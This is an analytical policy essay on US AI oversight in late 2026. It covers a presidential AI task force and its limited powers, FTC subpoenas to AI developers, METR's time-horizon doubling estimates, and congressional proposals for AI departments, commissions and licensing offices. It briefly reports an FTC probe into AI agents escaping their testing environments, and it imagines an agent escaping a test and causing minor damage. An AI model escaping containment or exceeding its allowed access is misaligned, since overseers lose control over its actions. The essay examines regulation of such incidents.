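Five days later Trump named the Force's leaders, all of whom already worked for him. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge. The others are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

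Stan reported that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its leader's regular job adds little power over companies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's authorization bill for fiscal 2027, reported in May 2026, includes a section on the director of national intelligence headed "No police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers" (*Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The committee was presumably worried about domestic spying, and the same worry would apply if an intelligence chief tried to search an AI company's records.

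The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, eleven days after Trump named its leaders. It adopted a charter, which started the 120 days, so the deadline falls on February 12, 2027. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) lists three committees:

- Michael leads one on reporting and response, which is to design a way for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.
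- Kupor leads one on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads one on law enforcement and responsibility.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, were to run a working group on carrying out the accord. The president's science advisers, led by Sacks, would study the risks. Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

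The Force, a new interagency group, has quickly divided the subject among named officials, which is what a coordinator can do best. Its leaders also warned AI companies that delay in reporting incidents "will not be tolerated", but the accord sets no deadline. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report and lets the attorney general seek penalties. The Force's warning has effect only if an agency with legal powers acts on it. Clayton acknowledged this when he told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing.

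### The staff changes of November 2026

On November 6, days after Republicans lost control of Congress, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Susie Wiles as chief of staff, according to Whisnant (2026), in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*. Wiles had been one of the two people the Force reported to. Miller took over on November 9, five weeks after the Force was created.

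Cairncross left later that month, and Clayton became acting national cyber director. Unless the accord's working group has been reorganized, Clayton now holds both of its leadership posts. He had become director of national intelligence only in August, so he took on three large jobs in about four months (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

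A White House official told Isenstadt and Curi that Clayton was already working closely with the cyber office on AI. Kirsten Davies, Trump's nominee to run that office, is helping him as a senior adviser. But Clayton spent the morning of November 22 on three television programs, mostly explaining a series of technology outages that officials did not attribute to a coordinated attack.

The Information described the White House as trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a leadership vacuum just as AI-powered threats were growing. "Vacuum" is a little strong, since Clayton is formally in charge. But Wiles's influence over AI rested on her working relationship with Trump and the agencies, which she could not hand to a successor.

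### What the FTC did

The FTC had opened an investigation that summer into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and confirmed that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

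| | Super Intelligence Force | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | President's announcement and a charter | Statute against unfair or deceptive business practices |
| How it gets information | Companies volunteer it under the accord | Subpoenas and demands for testimony, which courts can enforce |
| What it did by the end of October 2026 | Set up committees, ordered a risk study, warned companies | Demanded documents, then testimony |
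| What it can do to a company | Refer it to an agency | Sue, and seek orders that change its conduct |
| How long it lasts | 120 days, unless Trump extends it | Permanent |

In the same weeks, the FTC was asking for much the same information that the Force hoped companies would volunteer. The two differed in enforcement rather than speed, since a company can end up in court for ignoring a subpoena but only breaks a promise by ignoring the Force. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. No company seems to have said the same about the accord.

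The FTC's powers are still poorly suited to the problem. The commission has to show that a company deceived consumers, or treated them unfairly by causing substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid. A developer that admits its model may be dangerous has not deceived anyone, and if an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, lawyers could argue for years about whether consumers were the victims. The FTC also has no power to examine a model before its release. Its investigation has shown that it can compel answers, but it does not seem to have filed a case by early December, so it has not yet shown that it can make AI products safer.

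This episode supports giving somebody legal powers, but it is weak evidence that a commission should hold them. The FTC was down to two members when the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, and a single administrator with the same statutory powers could have sent the same subpoenas.

### A chairman with two jobs

Ferguson sits on the Force that cooperates with OpenAI and Anthropic while leading the agency that is investigating them. This gives the Force some leverage, since companies know that one of its leaders can order an investigation. It also gives a company under investigation a reason to please the president, who can fire him. Either company could suspect that its treatment depends on politics, and Anthropic has more reason to, because Michael, another of the Force's leaders, had a public fight with Anthropic's chief executive earlier in the year. The arrangement could now let a president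 combine agencies' powers against a disfavored company, as Justice Gorsuch worried, though nobody has shown that politics drove this investigation.

The double role may also discourage honest reporting. Suppose a company's AI agent escapes a test and does minor damage that outsiders have not noticed. The head of law enforcement on Michael's committee is already investigating other companies over similar escapes, so a cautious lawyer would advise the company to include as little as possible in any early warning to the committee.

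Aviation regulators faced this problem in the 1970s. The Federal Aviation Administration arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to collect confidential reports of near misses, and promised to limit penalties for people who reported honest mistakes. Congress similarly helped Koskinen's Year 2000 council by limiting companies' legal risk for sharing test results. The accord offers developers no such protection, and the Force cannot create it without Congress, because a promise from Clayton would not bind the courts or state attorneys general.

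Including METR in the investigation carries a similar risk. If outside testers expect subpoenas for what they find, fewer will want to do the work, and the government has few experts to replace them.

### How much changes in 120 days

METR is also the source of the best-known measure of AI's pace. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues for t months, the horizon grows by a factor of

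$$2^{\,t/3.6}$$

For 120 days, or 3.9 months, the factor is about 2.1. For two years it is about 102.

| Process | Time | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report under New York's law | 72 hours | 2% |
| The Force's report | 120 days | About 2 times |
| Reactor license decision under the 2025 order | 18 months | 32 times |
| California's automated-decision rules, first draft to adoption | 22 months | About 70 times |
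| A fast federal rule | 2 years | About 100 times |
| Creating California's privacy agency and publishing its first draft | 3 years | About 1,000 times |
| An average rule in GAO's sample | 4 years | About 10,000 times |

The lower rows are not forecasts. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold rise would take that to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and nobody has tested whether the trend holds at such lengths. The doubling time is also uncertain. The limit was about an hour in March 2025, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months, although METR now uses harder tasks and the two figures are not strictly comparable. At that rate, the limit would rise about 50 times in two years. At the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in early 2025, it would rise about 11 times.

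A model with a longer time horizon is not necessarily more dangerous. A model that can do a month of programming may be no better at making a weapon than one that can do a day's. Some rules also stay useful as models improve. A duty to report incidents within 72 hours makes as much sense for a model ten times as capable, but a list of approved tests may be useless by the time an agency publishes it.

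Even with these allowances, the slower rows are a serious problem for any regulator that has to write a detailed rule before it can act. The Force has a timing problem too. If its report describes the models of October 2026, those models will be about half as capable, by this measure, as the ones on sale when Trump receives it. Somebody will then have to act on the report after the Force's term has ended.

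### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Several members of Congress have proposed more permanent oversight. The most drastic current bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

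A single cabinet secretary would head the department. Like other departments, it would presumably depend on annual funding from Congress, so it would be easy to underfund once the alarm that led to its creation had passed.

The bill appeals to people worried about the speed of AI development mainly because of its ban. Under a ban, as under reactor licensing, an understaffed department would delay the industry, so companies would want the department to be adequately staffed. The ban also alarms critics. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that it would reach systems already in use. If so, the department would spend its first years deciding which existing products to exempt.

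Casar has since called a narrower ban, covering only recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. A smaller agency could enforce it, but inspectors would need access to a company's internal research to check compliance, and no federal agency has that access now.

### Commissions for digital companies

Other legislators have preferred commissions. Senator Michael Bennet proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission in 2022. He and Senator Peter Welch revised the bill in 2023 to also cover companies whose products generate content with AI. The commission's five Senate-confirmed members would make rules, investigate, impose fines, and apply stricter rules to the most important platforms. A council of technical experts and public representatives would propose standards to the commission.

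In July 2023, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a five-member Digital Consumer Protection Commission, with no more than three members from one party. The largest platforms would have needed a federal license, which the commission could revoke for repeated and serious lawbreaking. Because the requirement applied only to companies with a market value or sales of hundreds of billions of dollars, a small company with a dangerous model would not have needed a license.

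Neither bill became law, and both would need a new basis today. Their sponsors counted on a balanced membership to reassure both parties, but after *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the other party's members as soon as they voted against him. The commission would also start slowly because the Senate takes a long time to confirm commissioners.

The industry usually objects that existing agencies already regulate most harmful uses of AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, IBM's representative argued for regulating uses in this way, while OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency without enough money and scientists would be no match for the companies. His warning applies to every proposal here, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's loss of staff in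 the 1980s supports it.

### Licensing and testing offices

A third group of proposals would put a specialized office inside an existing department, as New York's law does. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Developers of the largest models would have to show that they had safeguards against the models' use in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, and the office could block the release of a model that lacked them.

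Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further on testing in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. It would set up an evaluation program under the energy secretary. Developers would have to hand over information about their most advanced systems and could not release them without taking part. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the secretary would have to propose a permanent oversight system before then.

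The Energy Department is a sensible place for such tests because its national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and scientists who know nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Horizon named the laboratories as a plausible place for evaluations if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation loses them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had suggested the department in mid-2025 as one place to test whether AI could help make such weapons. The department has less experience with consumer software, and it promotes AI research while being asked to judge AI's dangers, the kind of conflict that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

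Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the main case against licensing in a 2023 essay, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argue that the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so more people can afford to build one and a license requirement becomes harder to enforce every year. They add that licenses favor the few companies that can manage the paperwork, and that if everyone relies on the same few models, a single flaw can cause trouble everywhere.

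The first argument is the stronger one against a permanent system for models of a fixed ability, but it is weaker against licensing whichever models are most capable at the time, since those remain expensive. Licensing them would require an office that could raise its threshold without a two-year rulemaking. The Romney and Hawley bills both used 10^26 operations of computation as part of their test for which models to cover, and developers who learn to get more ability from less computation would fall below a fixed threshold.

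| Proposal | Who would run it | Main powers | Money | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of AI (Sanders and Casar, 2026) | A cabinet secretary | Enforcing a ban and a pause | Probably annual appropriations | Would outlaw products already in use |
| Federal Digital Platform Commission (Bennet, 2022; revised 2023) | Five members | Rules, investigations, fines | Annual appropriations | Duplicates existing agencies |
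| Digital Consumer Protection Commission (Warren and Graham, 2023) | Five members, at most three from one party | Licenses for the largest platforms | Annual appropriations | Size of the company decides who needs a license |
| AI safety review office (Romney and others, 2024) | One Senate-confirmed official in the Commerce Department | Blocking release of unsafe frontier models | Commerce Department's budget | Computation threshold would age quickly |
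| Evaluation program (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | The energy secretary | Compulsory testing, with daily fines | Energy Department's budget | Department also promotes AI; program would expire |

Funding is the least developed part of all these plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all its costs through fees on the companies it licenses, and data brokers' fees now fund much of the growth of California's privacy agency. The same method would suit AI licenses, since the developers are few and rich. Fees are steadier than yearly appropriations, but they make an agency depend on the industry's survival, which is one way regulators come to share an industry's interests.

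Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses before January 2029. The administration has so far preferred accords to regulation, so a bill to create a licensing office has little chance unless an accident changes minds. A testing mandate attached to a must-pass bill has a better chance, because Congress used defense acts to create the national cyber director's office and the Pentagon's AI steering committee. The new Congress takes office in early January 2027, and the Force's report is due about five weeks later.
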